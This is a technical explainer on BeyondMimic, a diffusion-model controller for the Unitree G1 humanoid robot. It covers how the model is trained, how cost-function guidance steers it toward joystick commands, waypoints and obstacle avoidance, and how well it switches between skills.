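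Even so, Omar and colleagues show that more training can remove most of the mismatch between a planner and a tracker. Fine-tuning the planner with reinforcement learning while leaving the tracker unchanged raised task success from 51.9% to 96.4%. Fine-tuning the tracker instead raised it to 89.3% at most. With a fine-tuned planner, a real G1 moved a box successfully in all 15 attempts.

Omar and colleagues had to train a separate planner for each kind of task, such as carrying, kicking and pushing. BeyondMimic's developers wanted to add a task by writing a cost function, without further training. A state-action model makes that possible, even if a specialized planner might be more reliable.

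### Recording the tracking policies

Liao and colleagues adapted Diffuse-CLoC to the G1. For distillation in the August version, they ran their walking policies in simulation and recorded the robot's states and actions.

A model trained only on recordings of perfect walks would make a small error, reach a posture that was not in its data, and make a larger error there, until the robot fell. To prevent this, the program adds noise to each command before sending it to the simulated joints, but records the command without the noise.

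For example, the noise might bend a knee too far, so that the robot starts to lean. The tracking policy responds with a command to straighten the robot, and the program records the lean together with that command. Omar and colleagues, who reproduced the procedure, used noise that drifts gradually, pushing a joint in one direction for several steps instead of shaking it back and forth. In Huang and colleagues' experience, diffusion models fail without such noise, although they suspect that it also caused some jitter in their character's feet.

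Liao and colleagues included random delays in the commands during training to prepare the diffusion model for its own slowness. They also varied the simulated physical properties while recording. PDP and Diffuse-CLoC did not include this variation because they controlled only simulated characters.

The recorded examples do not include the reference motion. A short stretch of a left turn looks much the same whether it comes from a dance or a stroll, so the model can learn to leave one recording and continue as in another. Leaving out the reference also means that nobody has to label the movements. Liao and colleagues call the training task-agnostic because it does not involve joysticks, waypoints or obstacles.

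However, the examples contain exact positions and velocities, which is one reason the August diffusion model relied on external motion capture. To avoid this reliance, Carroll, Peng and colleagues (2026) propose a diffusion model that receives only a history of readings from the robot's onboard sensors. During training, it has to predict the full future states and actions, so it must learn to infer the missing information from how the readings change.

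### Recovering a clean movement from noise

Each training example is a short window cut from a recorded run. Its observed part, *O*, contains the past *N* states and actions and the current state. Its future part, *τ*, contains the current action and the *H* states and actions that follow:

$$O_t = [s_{t-N}, a_{t-N}, \dots, s_t], \qquad \tau_t = [a_t, s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}, \dots, s_{t+H}, a_{t+H}]$$

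The training program adds random noise to the future part. For a number *x* in the window, the noisy version at level *k* is

$$x^k = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_k}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}\,\epsilon$$

where *ε* is a random number from a normal distribution. The factor *ᾱ*<sub>k</sub> is 1 at level 0, which leaves the movement clean, and close to 0 at the highest level, which leaves almost nothing but noise. If *ᾱ*<sub>k</sub> is 0.25, for example, a value of 0.8 becomes 0.4 plus 0.87 times the random number.

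The network receives the noisy future, the clean observations and the noise levels, and it has to output the original future. The loss is the mean squared error of its answer:

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{MSE}\big(x_{0,\theta}(\tau_t^k, O_t, k),\ \tau_t\big)$$

Here *x*<sub>0,θ</sub> is the network's estimate of the clean movement, and *θ* stands for its adjustable weights.

A squared-error loss normally encourages a network to predict an average. Diffusion avoids this by working in steps. At the start of generation, when everything is noise, the network's best estimate is indeed close to an average of the possible routes. But the program takes only a small step toward that estimate before asking the network again:

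$$\tau_t^{k-1} = \alpha_k\big(\tau_t^k - \gamma_k\,\epsilon_\theta(\tau_t^k, O_t, k) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma_k^2 I)\big)$$

The term *ε*<sub>θ</sub> is the noise that the network's estimate implies, and the last term adds a little fresh noise. The values *α*<sub>k</sub>, *γ*<sub>k</sub> and *σ*<sub>k</sub> are fixed for each level. After a few steps, the movement is by chance slightly to the left or right. The network's next estimate then leans toward that side, and the remaining steps fill in the details of a single route. A cost function steers the result by slightly adjusting the movement during these steps.

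States and actions have separate noise levels, *k*<sub>s</sub> and *k*<sub>a</sub>. In Diffuse-CLoC, every time step also has its own level, drawn at random during training, so the network learns to handle sequences in which the near future is less noisy than the far future. This lets it reuse unfinished predictions. Huang and colleagues keep the actions at level 4 of 20 and the reused states at level 14, because steering has little effect on states that are almost clean.

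BeyondMimic's August model is close to a copy of Diffuse-CLoC, with shorter predictions.

| Setting | Diffuse-CLoC | BeyondMimic, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Past steps | 4 | 4 |
| Future steps for states | 32 | 16 |
| Future steps for actions | 16 | 8 |
| Transformer layers | 6 | 6 |
| Attention heads per layer | 8 | 4 |
| Parameters | 19.95 million | 19.95 million |
| Denoising steps | 20 | 20 |

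The attention heads are parallel sets of weights that can each pick out a different relationship between the items in the sequence. Both models predict fewer actions than states because actions further in the future vary more. In the August model, the loss excludes actions beyond the eighth step. Such a network is tiny compared with today's language models, which helps keep it fast.

### Body positions or joint angles

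Liao and colleagues had to decide how to describe the robot's state to the diffusion model. A joint description gives the angle and speed of each of the robot's 29 joints, while a body description gives the position and velocity of each of its 29 body parts in three-dimensional space. Both also include the position, velocity and orientation of the robot's root, the body part that represents its overall movement. In total, the joint description takes 67 numbers and the body description takes 183.

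The team trained a model with each description and ran it 50 times on each of two tasks. In the first, the robot walked for 15 seconds in simulation while a disturbance changed its velocity by up to 0.5 m/s once a second. In the second, it had to follow joystick commands to go forward, backward, turn left and turn right, for three seconds each. A run counted as a failure if the robot lost its balance or didn't follow a command.

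| State description | Walking with disturbances | Joystick |
|---|---|---|
| Body positions and velocities | 100% | 80% |
| Joint angles and speeds | 72% | 0% |

Liao and colleagues explain that errors in joint angles add up along a limb. In a straight leg with a 30 cm thigh and a 30 cm shin, an error of 3 degrees in the predicted hip angle puts the foot about 3 cm out of place. The same error at the knee adds about 1.5 cm, and an error in the pelvis's tilt adds more. If the model predicts the foot's position directly, an error in the hip does not carry over to the foot.

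The joystick's cost function uses only the root's velocity, which is the same in both descriptions, so a difference in how easily the cost can be calculated doesn't explain the joystick result. Liao and colleagues believe that the joint-angle model's walking was already fragile and that steering pushed it into situations it had not learned to handle. They could not fix the problem with careful tuning.

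With 50 runs per task, differences this large cannot be due to chance. But the test covers only walking, and it does not separate the effect of the description's form from the effect of its length. Body positions also contain a lot of redundant information, which may help the network detect and correct inconsistent predictions.

### Compressing the joint commands

The August model could walk in many styles but had trouble moving between distinct skills. Liao and colleagues picture each skill as a curve on a surface of possible movements. The robot can change skills where two curves cross, and steering can push it from one curve to another nearby. If the desired skill is too far away, the robot continues with its current one. Huang and colleagues saw a similar problem with Diffuse-CLoC and suspect that the recent past influences the next action too strongly, so a walking character tends to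 keep walking.

In the November 2025 version, Liao and colleagues brought the agile skills into the model and had it generate a latent, or compressed code, in place of each joint command. As Omar and colleagues describe it, the latent comes from an autoencoder for actions. An autoencoder consists of two networks: an encoder that compresses the 29 commands into a shorter code and a decoder that turns the code back into commands. The sequence that the diffusion model generates then becomes

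$$\tau_t = [z_t, s_{t+1}, z_{t+1}, \dots, s_{t+H}, z_{t+H}]$$

where *z* is the latent. The states remain uncompressed, so a cost function can still refer to the robot's position or speed.

Robotics researchers often use a variational autoencoder, whose encoder outputs a mean and a spread for each number in the code. A random draw from that range goes to the decoder. A typical loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VAE}} = \lVert a - \hat a \rVert^2 + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\mathcal{N}(\mu, \sigma^2)\,\Vert\,\mathcal{N}(0, 1)\big)$$

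The first part of the loss penalizes the difference between the original command *a* and the reconstructed command *â*. The second part keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution, with a strength set by the weight *β*. Because the codes are slightly random, the decoder learns to produce similar commands from similar codes.

This tolerance should help most with agile skills. In a cartwheel, the shoulders, waist, hips and knees have to push together within a fraction of a second. A diffusion model that generates 29 separate commands can get each one slightly wrong in a different direction. With the tracking policies' action scales, an error of 0.4 in one command changes the requested torque by a tenth of that motor's maximum. A walking robot can correct for such errors over the next few steps, but a robot upside down on its hands has little time to do so. A decoder trained on successful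 movements tends to turn a slightly wrong code into a coordinated set of commands.

Liao and colleagues tested this idea by having the latent diffusion model and a version without the latent perform a cartwheel in simulation. According to Frontier's summary of the November preprint, the latent model succeeded 95% of the time and the other version 5%. This was the largest difference in any of BeyondMimic's published ablations, which are experiments that remove one part of a system to measure its effect.

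Frontier does not give the number of attempts, but percentages of 5 and 95 require at least 19 attempts per version, so luck is not a plausible explanation. The comparison covers only one skill, so it is weaker evidence of how much the latent helps with kicks, rolls or running. Walking evidently does not require a latent, since the August model walked without one.

The benefit may also depend on what else the decoder receives. In *MIMIC-MJX* (2025), a system that trains simulated animals to copy recorded behaviour, the decoder receives the latent and the body's current sensor readings, so the same latent can produce a stronger push when a knee has bent too far. Omar and colleagues describe BeyondMimic's autoencoder too briefly to show whether its decoder works this way. If it does, the decoder acts as a small feedback controller, and some of the improvement in the cartwheel comes from quick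 corrections rather than compression. BeyondMimic would then be closer to a planner with a tracker than its single-model design suggests.

Compression also limits the robot to commands that the decoder can produce. *NaP-Control* (2026) criticizes earlier controllers built on variational autoencoders, such as PULSE, for limited expressiveness and poor continuity over time, especially when they choose one code at a time. BeyondMimic addresses the continuity problem by generating a whole sequence of codes together with the states they should lead to. The limit on expressiveness remains, though a decoder trained on cartwheels and flip kicks can still produce a wide range of movements.

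The cartwheel result is also relevant to the box-carrying test, in which a state-action model without a latent placed only 8.2% of boxes correctly. The November version of BeyondMimic, which has a latent, might do considerably better, but Omar and colleagues did not test it. The August model tended to get stuck, and adding the latent did not entirely fix this problem. Liao and colleagues still list repeating the same motion pattern among the November model's failures.

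## Steering the model toward a new goal with a cost function

On its own, the diffusion model generates a likely continuation of what the robot is already doing. A walking robot will probably keep walking, but its direction depends on chance. BeyondMimic uses classifier guidance to give the robot a goal without retraining the network. At every denoising step, the software shifts the predicted movement slightly to lower its cost.

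### From Bayes' rule to a cost gradient

The model has learned *p*(*τ*), the probability of a future movement *τ*. The user wants movements that are probable given a goal *g*. Bayes' rule connects the two:

$$p(\tau \mid g) = \frac{p(\tau)\,p(g \mid \tau)}{p(g)}$$

Here *p*(*g*|*τ*) is the probability that a given movement meets the goal. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The gradient with respect to the movement then removes *p*(*g*), which is the same for every movement:

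$$\nabla_\tau \log p(\tau \mid g) = \nabla_\tau \log p(\tau) + \nabla_\tau \log p(g \mid \tau)$$

The term ∇ log *p*(*τ*) points toward movements that resemble the training data. The network already supplies it, because the noise it predicts, rescaled and with its sign reversed, points in this direction. The other term is what the goal adds. In image generation it came from a classifier, a network trained to recognize dogs, for example, which is how the method got its name. Liao and colleagues need no classifier, because they define the probability through a cost *G*:

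$$p(g \mid \tau) \propto \exp(-G(\tau))$$

The logarithm of this is −*G* plus a constant, so the gradient becomes

$$\nabla_\tau \log p(\tau \mid g) = \nabla_\tau \log p(\tau) - \nabla_\tau G(\tau)$$

Suppose the model gives a walking robot a 90% chance of continuing straight ahead and a 10% chance of turning left, and the goal is on the left. If going straight has a cost of 3 and turning has a cost of 0.5, multiplying each probability by e<sup>−cost</sup> gives 0.9 × e<sup>−3</sup> = 0.045 for going straight and 0.1 × e<sup>−0.5</sup> = 0.061 for turning. Rescaled to add up to 100%, these values give the left turn a probability of about 58%.

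In practice the result is only approximate. A cost such as the distance to a door makes sense for a clean movement, but the movement still contains noise during denoising. The usual workaround is to calculate the cost from the network's current estimate of the clean movement, which is rough in early steps and improves later.

### Why the model has to predict states

The cost has to be computed from predicted states because joint commands alone do not show where the robot will end up. BeyondMimic's predicted movement includes the robot's position, so the gradient of the cost can be derived in one line of algebra.

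That gradient directly changes only the predicted states, not the commands. The commands change at the next denoising step because the network generates them to match the states. The same applies to the November 2025 version, where compressed codes replace the commands.

The predicted states can also come from a separate model. DynaGuide (Du and Song, 2025) steers existing diffusion policies for robot arms by using a second network to predict what the arm's actions will lead to. This makes it possible to steer a policy that outputs only actions, but the second network has to be accurate, and for a humanoid it would have to predict balance and foot contact.

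### Joystick and waypoint

The joystick cost compares the predicted velocity with the requested one:

$$G_{\text{js}}(\tau) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{t'=t}^{t+H} \lVert v_{t'} - g_v \rVert^2$$

*H* is the number of future steps in the prediction, *v* is the horizontal velocity of the robot's root, and *g*<sub>v</sub> is the velocity the user asks for. The formula has no term for the legs, the arms or the direction the robot faces. To go left, the robot may turn or sidestep, depending on which is more probable from its current stride.

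For a waypoint, the robot has to arrive and then stop:

$$G_{\text{wp}}(\tau) = \sum_{t'=t}^{t+H} \left[(1-e^{-2d})\,\lVert p_{t'} - g_p \rVert^2 + e^{-2d}\,\lVert v_{t'} \rVert^2\right]$$

Here *p* is the root's predicted position, *g*<sub>p</sub> is the waypoint, and *d* is the distance between them in metres. As *d* shrinks, the exponential shifts the weight from reaching the waypoint to stopping there.

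| Distance from the waypoint | Weight on distance | Weight on stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 m | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| 0.35 m | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 m | 0.18 | 0.82 |

Liao and colleagues treat these weights as constants when they calculate the gradient. Otherwise the robot could reduce the penalty on its speed by moving away from the waypoint, where speed is penalized less. If the robot were 0.3 m from the waypoint and moving at 1.5 m/s, this effect would outweigh the pull toward the waypoint, and guidance would push the robot away.

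The pull weakens as the robot nears the waypoint. At 10 m it is about five times as strong as at 2 m, so a distant waypoint could distort the movement unless the software limits the gradient or the engineer adds intermediate waypoints. At 5 cm it is about 1/400 as strong as at 2 m, and the robot may well stop a few centimetres short. That is good enough for walking to a chosen spot but probably not for standing exactly in front of a door handle. In the November preprint, Liao and colleagues acknowledge that guidance works better for coarse goals than fine ones.

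### Obstacles

To keep the robot away from obstacles, the software builds a signed distance field, a function that gives the distance from any point to the surface of the nearest obstacle. The distance is negative inside the obstacle. For a single round pillar, it is the distance to the pillar's axis minus the pillar's radius. The software treats each body part *b* as a sphere of radius *r*<sub>b</sub> and adds up a penalty *B* for all of them:

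$$G_{\text{sdf}}(\tau) = \sum_{t'=t}^{t+H}\sum_{b} B\big(\text{SDF}(P_{b,t'}) - r_b,\ \delta\big)$$

*P* is the position of the body part, so the input to *B* is the clearance between the sphere and the obstacle. If an arm comes too close while the torso has plenty of room, the robot can therefore pull in the arm instead of changing its route.

For the penalty, Liao and colleagues use a relaxed barrier function. As long as the clearance *x* is at least a threshold *δ*, the penalty is −ln *x*. Below the threshold, a quadratic curve takes over:

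$$B = u + \tfrac{1}{2}u^2 - \ln\delta, \qquad u = \frac{\delta - x}{\delta}$$

Here *u* is the missing clearance as a fraction of the threshold.

An ordinary logarithmic barrier becomes infinite at the surface and is undefined inside it. Early in denoising, the prediction is mostly noise and may put a hand in the middle of a pillar, where the quadratic curve still gives a finite push outward. The two curves meet with the same value and slope. The table uses a threshold of 10 cm as an example.

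| Clearance | Penalty | Push away from the obstacle (change in penalty per metre) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0 | 1 |
| 50 cm | 0.69 | 2 |
| 10 cm | 2.30 | 10 |
| 0 (touching) | 3.80 | 20 |
| −10 cm (inside the obstacle) | 6.30 | 30 |

### Key poses

According to Liao and colleagues, motion inpainting, the November task of filling in movement between given poses, also works through classifier guidance. The August preprint has no formula for it, but a cost in the same style as the others would be

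$$G_{\text{key}}(\tau) = \sum_{t' \in K}\sum_{b} \lVert P_{b,t'} - p^*_{b,t'} \rVert^2$$

where *K* is the set of moments with a specified pose and *p*\* is the position that the pose gives for each body part. The moments in between add nothing to the cost, so there the model's training alone determines the movement.

Such a cost can apply only to moments within the prediction horizon, which was 0.64 seconds in the November version. A pose specified for two seconds from now would have no effect for the first 1.36 seconds, so something else, such as a waypoint, would have to bring the robot to roughly the right place by then.

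A second difficulty is that one pose changes only one moment in the predicted sequence, so the next denoising step may smooth the change away as if it were noise. *Guided Motion Diffusion for Controllable Human Motion Synthesis* (Karunratanakul, Preechakul and colleagues, 2023), a paper on animation, calls this the sparse guidance problem. Its method turns the isolated signal into a denser one that also guides the neighbouring frames.

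### One guided step

Suppose the robot is walking at 0.5 m/s and the user asks for 1.5 m/s in the same direction. At some point during denoising, the network's estimate shows the robot continuing at 0.5 m/s. For each predicted moment, the cost and its gradient are

$$G = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.5 - 1.5)^2 = 0.5, \qquad \frac{\partial G}{\partial v} = 0.5 - 1.5 = -1$$

The software moves the velocity against the gradient. With a step size of 0.2, chosen for illustration because the August preprint gives none, the new velocity is

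$$v_{\text{new}} = 0.5 - 0.2 \times (-1) = 0.7\ \text{m/s}$$

The predicted velocity no longer matches the predicted motion of the rest of the body. At two steps a second, walking at 0.7 m/s requires 35 cm steps, but the predicted steps are still 25 cm long. The training data contain no walks with that mismatch, so in its next estimate the network tends to move the swinging foot further forward, tilt the torso and advance the later positions of the pelvis. It also changes the joint commands to match.

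The software then calculates the gradient again. If the network left the velocity at 0.7 m/s, the next shift would raise it to 0.86 m/s. The network may instead lower it somewhat, particularly for the first few moments of the prediction, since no recorded robot tripled its speed in a fiftieth of a second. In the resulting plan, the robot should accelerate over several strides. The robot carries out the beginning of the plan, and the next prediction starts with the robot already moving a little faster.

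This also explains how the robot can change from walking to running without a separate command. At a high requested speed, most of the examples that fit are of running, so the network's estimates start to resemble a run. 网易 reports that the robot in the journal version switches between the two in response to the speed command.

### Adding costs together

An engineer can combine goals by adding their costs, each with its own weight:

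$$G(\tau) = w_1 G_{\text{wp}}(\tau) + w_2 G_{\text{sdf}}(\tau)$$

Two goals can be combined by adding their costs, because multiplying the probabilities of meeting each goal means multiplying two exponentials, which adds their exponents. In August, Liao and colleagues showed the robot walking to waypoints while avoiding obstacles, but they do not give the weights they used for the costs.

The weights matter because the costs have different units and scales. Suppose a waypoint is 2 m ahead with a pillar beside it, so that each of the robot's 29 body parts has about 2 m of clearance. The waypoint pulls the robot forward with a strength of 3.9. The pillar pushes each body part back with a strength of 0.5, but the pushes total 14.5, so with equal weights the robot would back away from its goal.

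Even well-chosen weights can fail when a wide wall stands between the robot and the waypoint. The waypoint cost steers the robot straight ahead, the obstacle cost steers it straight back, and neither steers it sideways. The random noise in diffusion can solve this at a narrow pillar, where a small shift to one side opens a route. At a wall several metres wide, a robot that predicts 0.64 seconds ahead would probably stop. It needs a separate path planner, or a person, to place a waypoint at the end of the wall.

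Diffuse-CLoC, the animation method that BeyondMimic adapted, shows that simple costs can produce a range of behaviors. Researchers at the RAI Institute had a simulated character touch a ball with its right hand and follow a path, with additional costs for its speed and heading. To make the character jump from platform to platform, they used a cost that penalized sinking into the platforms and put a waypoint on each one. In one continuous run, the character followed a route, jumped across platforms and reached a waypoint behind a set of pillars.

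### Calling up a kick

NetEase reports that the robot can switch from joystick-controlled walking to a roll, a spin kick or a flip kick, and then back to walking. The training examples have no labels, so a user cannot request a spin kick from the diffusion model by name. Instead, the user has to write a cost function that describes some feature of the kick that distinguishes it from walking.

The most obvious way to trigger a kick is with a key pose. When the user presses a button, the software could replace the joystick cost with one that is lowest if the robot has a leg raised and its pelvis turned half a second later. The network would then fill in the wind-up, because in its training data a pose like that follows a particular weight shift and arm swing. After the kick, the software would restore the joystick cost. Leaving it on throughout could spoil the kick by pushing the robot forward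 while it is turning on one foot.

The August model, trained only on walking, could not have done this.

### One control cycle on the robot

In the August version, one cycle ran as follows:

1. The state estimator and the external motion-capture system supplied the robot's position, velocity and posture. Motion capture also supplied the positions of the waypoints and obstacles.
2. A laptop with an Nvidia RTX 4060 Mobile graphics chip received the current state along with the four previous states and actions.
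3. Starting from random noise, the laptop ran 20 denoising steps. In each one, the network estimated the clean movement, and the software calculated the gradient of the cost and shifted the prediction.
4. The robot received new joint commands, and the laptop began the next prediction from the latest measurements.

The 20 denoising steps took about 20 milliseconds in total. The open-source library CppAD calculated the gradients by automatic differentiation, which applies the rules of calculus to a formula written as computer code. Engineers could therefore change the goal without working out derivatives by hand.

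The prediction ran in a separate thread, so the robot did not have to pause for it. Each new command was therefore based on slightly old measurements, a delay that Liao and colleagues had simulated in training.

Predicting again after every step takes more computing time but lets the robot react quickly to a push or a new joystick command. If the robot carried out several steps of each prediction, the laptop would compute less, but the robot could not change its plan until the next prediction.

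The latent model of November 2025 also has to run its decoder in every cycle. For the journal version, NetEase (网易) mentions a real-time C++ system running on a CPU and a mobile graphics chip of moderate power. The August laptop would also fit that description, so the diffusion model may still have been running off the robot. Motion capture still supplied the robot's location and the scene layout in the November waypoint and obstacle demonstrations.

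### Guidance that is too weak or too strong

The cost is multiplied by a weight *w*, and a larger weight makes guidance stronger. In the earlier example, a walking robot could go straight ahead or turn left toward its goal. The table adds an impossible movement, in which the robot glides left without moving its feet. This movement would meet the goal perfectly, but the model gives it a probability of one in a million.

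| Movement | Cost | No guidance | *w* = 1 | *w* = 5 | *w* = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk straight ahead | 3 | 90% | 42% | under 0.01% | 0% |
| Turn left | 0.5 | 10% | 58% | 99.98% | 3% |
| Glide left | 0 | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.01% | 97% |

With a low guidance weight, the robot often carries on as before despite the new goal. At a weight of 5, it almost always turns. At 30, the cost overrides what the model has learned about movement, and the model predicts motion that no robot can carry out. The joint commands for that motion are unreliable because the network has never been trained on anything like it, and a real robot would probably fall.

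The safe range depends on the model. A model that walks reliably can tolerate a stronger push than one that is close to falling, such as the joint-angle model that failed every joystick test.

Increasing the cost's weight also does little to help a robot that is stuck in its current skill switch to another. The gradient indicates only which small change to the current movement would lower the cost. Some poses halfway between a walk and a cartwheel appear in neither, so a larger weight may push the robot into those poses without getting it to the cartwheel.

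Random error in the gradient also makes guidance less reliable. *UniPhys*, a diffusion controller for simulated characters, reduces this error by averaging the gradient over several random samples, a technique called Monte Carlo guidance. In a test where the character had to reach a goal, *UniPhys* succeeded 26% of the time with one sample, 82% with three and 98% with five. Going from one sample to five slowed it only from 9.2 to 8.7 frames per second, though even the faster rate is far too slow for a robot that needs 50 commands a second. The August preprint on BeyondMimic describes no such averaging. If BeyondMimic's guidance has the same weakness, averaging could improve it without slowing it much, since a graphics chip can process several samples at once.

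### Learning the goals during training

The main alternative is to make the goal one of the network's inputs during training. *MaskedMimic* (Tessler, Guo and colleagues, 2024) does this for simulated characters. Parts of the target movement are hidden at random, and the network learns to produce a full movement from the rest. A user can then control the same trained network by specifying the position of any joint at any time, steering with a joystick or describing the movement in words.

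MaskedMimic needs no cost gradient at run time and has no guidance weight to tune. Its network was also trained to follow goals, so a normal request does not push it away from its training data. But users can express a goal only through the inputs that the network was trained with. An engineer who wants the robot to keep its left hand away from a hot pipe can add a term to BeyondMimic's cost. With MaskedMimic, the engineer would have to express this as target positions or retrain the controller.

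Diffusion models can also take goals as inputs. NVIDIA's *Kimodo* feeds a text prompt and constraints such as key poses into the network at every denoising step. NVIDIA has also shown real-time control of a G1 with a related model, ARDY, which accepts waypoints from a mouse and velocity commands from a keyboard. In the demonstration, ARDY generates the movement and a separate tracking policy, SONIC, carries it out. This is the planner-and-tracker design that BeyondMimic was meant to replace.

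*DreamControl* (2025) also uses guided diffusion, but for a different purpose. According to *DreamControl-v2*, by Harithas, Kwak and colleagues, *DreamControl* uses a diffusion model of human motion to guide reinforcement learning during training. The method is aimed at tasks in which a humanoid moves around and handles objects. BeyondMimic's costs are poorly suited to such tasks because a cost can score only what the model predicts, and BeyondMimic predicts only the robot's body. For example, a cost can bring the hand to a drawer handle, but it cannot score how far the drawer has opened.

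Two BeyondMimic researchers, Xiaoyu Huang and C. Karen Liu, have also worked on a system that combines skills during training. *Perceptive Humanoid Parkour* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses motion matching, which searches a library of recordings for pieces that fit together, to build long sequences of agile movements. The researchers then train a policy that detects obstacles with the robot's own sensors, and their G1 runs at about 3 m/s and does parkour for 60 seconds at a time. *Generalizing from References using a Multi-Task Reference and Goal-Driven RL Framework* (Wang, Mungai and colleagues, 2026) combines imitation with goals in reinforcement learning, so that a humanoid can walk, jump and climb among boxes. Both methods require engineers to choose the type of task before training, but the policy can then practise that task thousands of times, including recovering from its own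 mistakes.

Du and Song compared guidance with giving the model the goal as an input, using robot arms instead of humanoids. When the goal was poorly described, guidance succeeded 5.4 times as often. This supports using guidance for requests that nobody planned for, although an awkward movement can make a humanoid fall, which is not a risk for a robot arm bolted to a table.

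## How well the combined skills handle unseen tasks

The diffusion model was trained without goals, so every joystick command, waypoint and obstacle is new to it. The order of the movements can also be new, such as a walk, a roll and another walk. The movements themselves should resemble the training data. The tests therefore measure how well the model selects and joins familiar movements, not whether it can produce a new one, such as climbing a ladder.

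The evidence consists partly of counted runs and measurements in simulation and partly of demonstrations.

| Task | Version | Setting | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking while being pushed | August 2025 | Simulation | 50 of 50 runs |
| Joystick, four directions | August 2025 | Probably simulation | 40 of 50 runs |
| Joystick, waypoints and obstacles | August 2025 | Robot | Demonstration |
| Walking at a requested speed | November 2025 | Simulation | 12.14% error |
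| Running at a requested speed | November 2025 | Simulation | 13.65% error |
| Switching from walking to running | November 2025 | Robot | Demonstration |
| Waypoints and obstacles | November 2025 | Robot | Demonstration |
| Filling in between key poses | November 2025 | Robot, according to the abstract | Demonstration |
| Walking into a roll or kick and back | Journal article | Unclear | Demonstration |

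### Following a joystick

The push test had no goal, so it shows how steady the August model was without steering. The simulated robot stayed up through about 750 pushes. For a 35 kg robot, the strongest pushes were equivalent to a force of 175 newtons for a tenth of a second, and the average push was half as strong. Liao and colleagues counted a fall only when the head dropped below 20 cm, so a robot that had sunk to its knees would still have passed, although a robot controlled by a model that has learned only walking is unlikely to kneel for long.

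Steering made the task harder, and the same model failed 10 of its 50 joystick runs. With only 50 runs, the true success rate could plausibly be from about 67% to 89%. The preprint marks only the push test as simulated, but the joystick test probably was too. The rival joint-angle model failed all 50 joystick runs, and few teams would let that happen on a real robot.

Each run lasted 12 seconds and contained four commands. If every command was equally likely to fail, each succeeded about 95% of the time. At that rate, a robot given a new command every three seconds would get through a minute without failing only about a third of the time. That is reliable enough for a research demonstration but not for a robot that has to work near people.

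For the November version, Liao and colleagues measured how closely the simulated robot matched a requested speed. The error was 12.14% for walking, or about 12 cm/s at 1 m/s, and 13.65% for running, or about 34 cm/s at 2.5 m/s.

The practical effect of these errors depends on their direction. If the robot were always 12.14% too slow, it would cover 8.8 m in the time it should take to cover 10 m. But some of the error may come from walking like a person, because a walking body speeds up and slows down a little with every step even when its average speed is right. Someone steering by eye can also correct a steady error by pushing the joystick further.

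Guidance itself causes some error, because it is a compromise between the requested speed and the speed the model considers likely. In a simplified case, the model's predictions follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the requested speed is *g*, and the joystick cost has the weight *w*. The most probable speed is then

$$v = \frac{\mu/\sigma^2 + w\,g}{1/\sigma^2 + w}$$

Suppose the mean is 0.8 m/s, the standard deviation is 0.2 m/s and the user asks for 1 m/s. With a weight of 25, the result is 0.9 m/s. A weight of 100 raises it to 0.96 m/s, but too much weight produces movements the robot cannot carry out. The gap between the requested and resulting speeds should shrink over the next few predictions, because each starts from a slightly higher speed. It should remain largest at speeds that are rare in the recordings, perhaps between a brisk walk and a slow run.

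The percentages would be easier to judge beside those of another controller. Unitree's built-in controller would be a natural choice, since viewers had already compared it with BeyondMimic's tracking policies. If it followed speed commands much more closely, the comparison would show how much accuracy BeyondMimic gives up for more human-like movement.

### Switching between skills

网易 reports that the robot can go from a joystick-controlled walk into a roll, a spin kick or a flip kick and back, but it is unclear whether the real robot has done this. Frontier's summary of what ran on hardware in the November version lists the change from walking to running and obstacle avoidance, but no rolls or kicks from a joystick-controlled walk.

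Walking, running, the roll and the two kicks make five skills, so there are 20 possible switches from one skill directly to another. 网易 describes eight of them, from walking to each of the other four skills and back. Walking is convenient to switch into and out of because the body is upright and at least one foot is always on the ground. Going straight from a run into a roll, or from one kick into the other, would be much harder.

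The timing of a switch within the stride also matters. A spin kick needs one particular foot on the ground, so if the user presses the button during the wrong half of the stride, the robot has to take another step first. A thorough test would trigger every switch at many points in the stride and count the falls. Fifty attempts at each of the 20 switches would take only 1,000 simulated runs.

Some of these switches may already be in the training data. A performer in a LAFAN1 fight scene, for example, usually takes a few steps before kicking. If the model learned its spin kick from such a recording, it has examples of going from a step to a kick, but if it learned from a short clip of a single kick, it has to generate that transition without an example. Comparing each generated switch with the most similar stretch of training data would show how much of the switch is new.

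In August, Liao and colleagues called difficulty moving between distinct skills a key limitation of diffusion models that generate actions. The latent version from November is clearly better at this, since one model can now produce a walk, a run and a flip kick. The latent also made simulated cartwheels far more reliable, but that test measured success at only one skill, not across a range of switches between skills.

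The training data also changed. The August model learned only from walking motions, so it could not switch to a kick. Adding recordings of agile motions gives the model new skills and may also provide poses that connect the old ones. The better switching could therefore come from the latent, the added data or both. Training a model without a latent on the November data and counting its successful switches would separate their effects.

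Liao and colleagues acknowledge that, even with the latent, the November model can still get stuck repeating a movement pattern. In the recordings, the last few states of a walking cycle nearly always lead into the next part of the same cycle, so continuing the cycle is the most probable prediction.

For example, suppose a dancer repeats a step 49 times for every time she moves on to something else. Without guidance, the model then has a 2% chance of moving on after each step. To make the two equally likely, the cost of moving on must be lower than the cost of repeating by 3.9, the natural logarithm of 49. With a smaller difference, the robot still repeats the step most of the time.

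### Waypoints, obstacles and key poses

In August, the real G1 walked to waypoints and around obstacles, but the preprint doesn't give a success rate or the number and spacing of the obstacles. Spacing matters a lot because a robot can pass one pillar in an open hall with only a slight change of direction, but has to control its shoulders, arms and feet separately in a narrow gap.

The closest measured result is the 96% success rate of Diffuse-CLoC's simulated character among pillars. But that character had perfect information about its own body and a horizon of about one second. BeyondMimic's 0.64-second horizon is closer to the half-second horizon that failed, so the 96% may not apply to the G1.

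The November abstract lists motion inpainting among the tasks that transferred to hardware without further training. A useful score would have to measure both the robot's balance and its distance from the requested poses, because a robot could stay upright by ignoring an awkward pose, or match the pose and fall. Falls are a concern even in simulation, where Diffuse-CLoC's character fell in 31% of its runs on a similar task.

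### Help from motion capture

Motion capture supplied the positions of the robot, the waypoints and the obstacles, so the software had an accurate map of everything the robot needed to avoid. It did not have to recognize objects, infer the shape of their hidden sides or distinguish obstacles from shadows.

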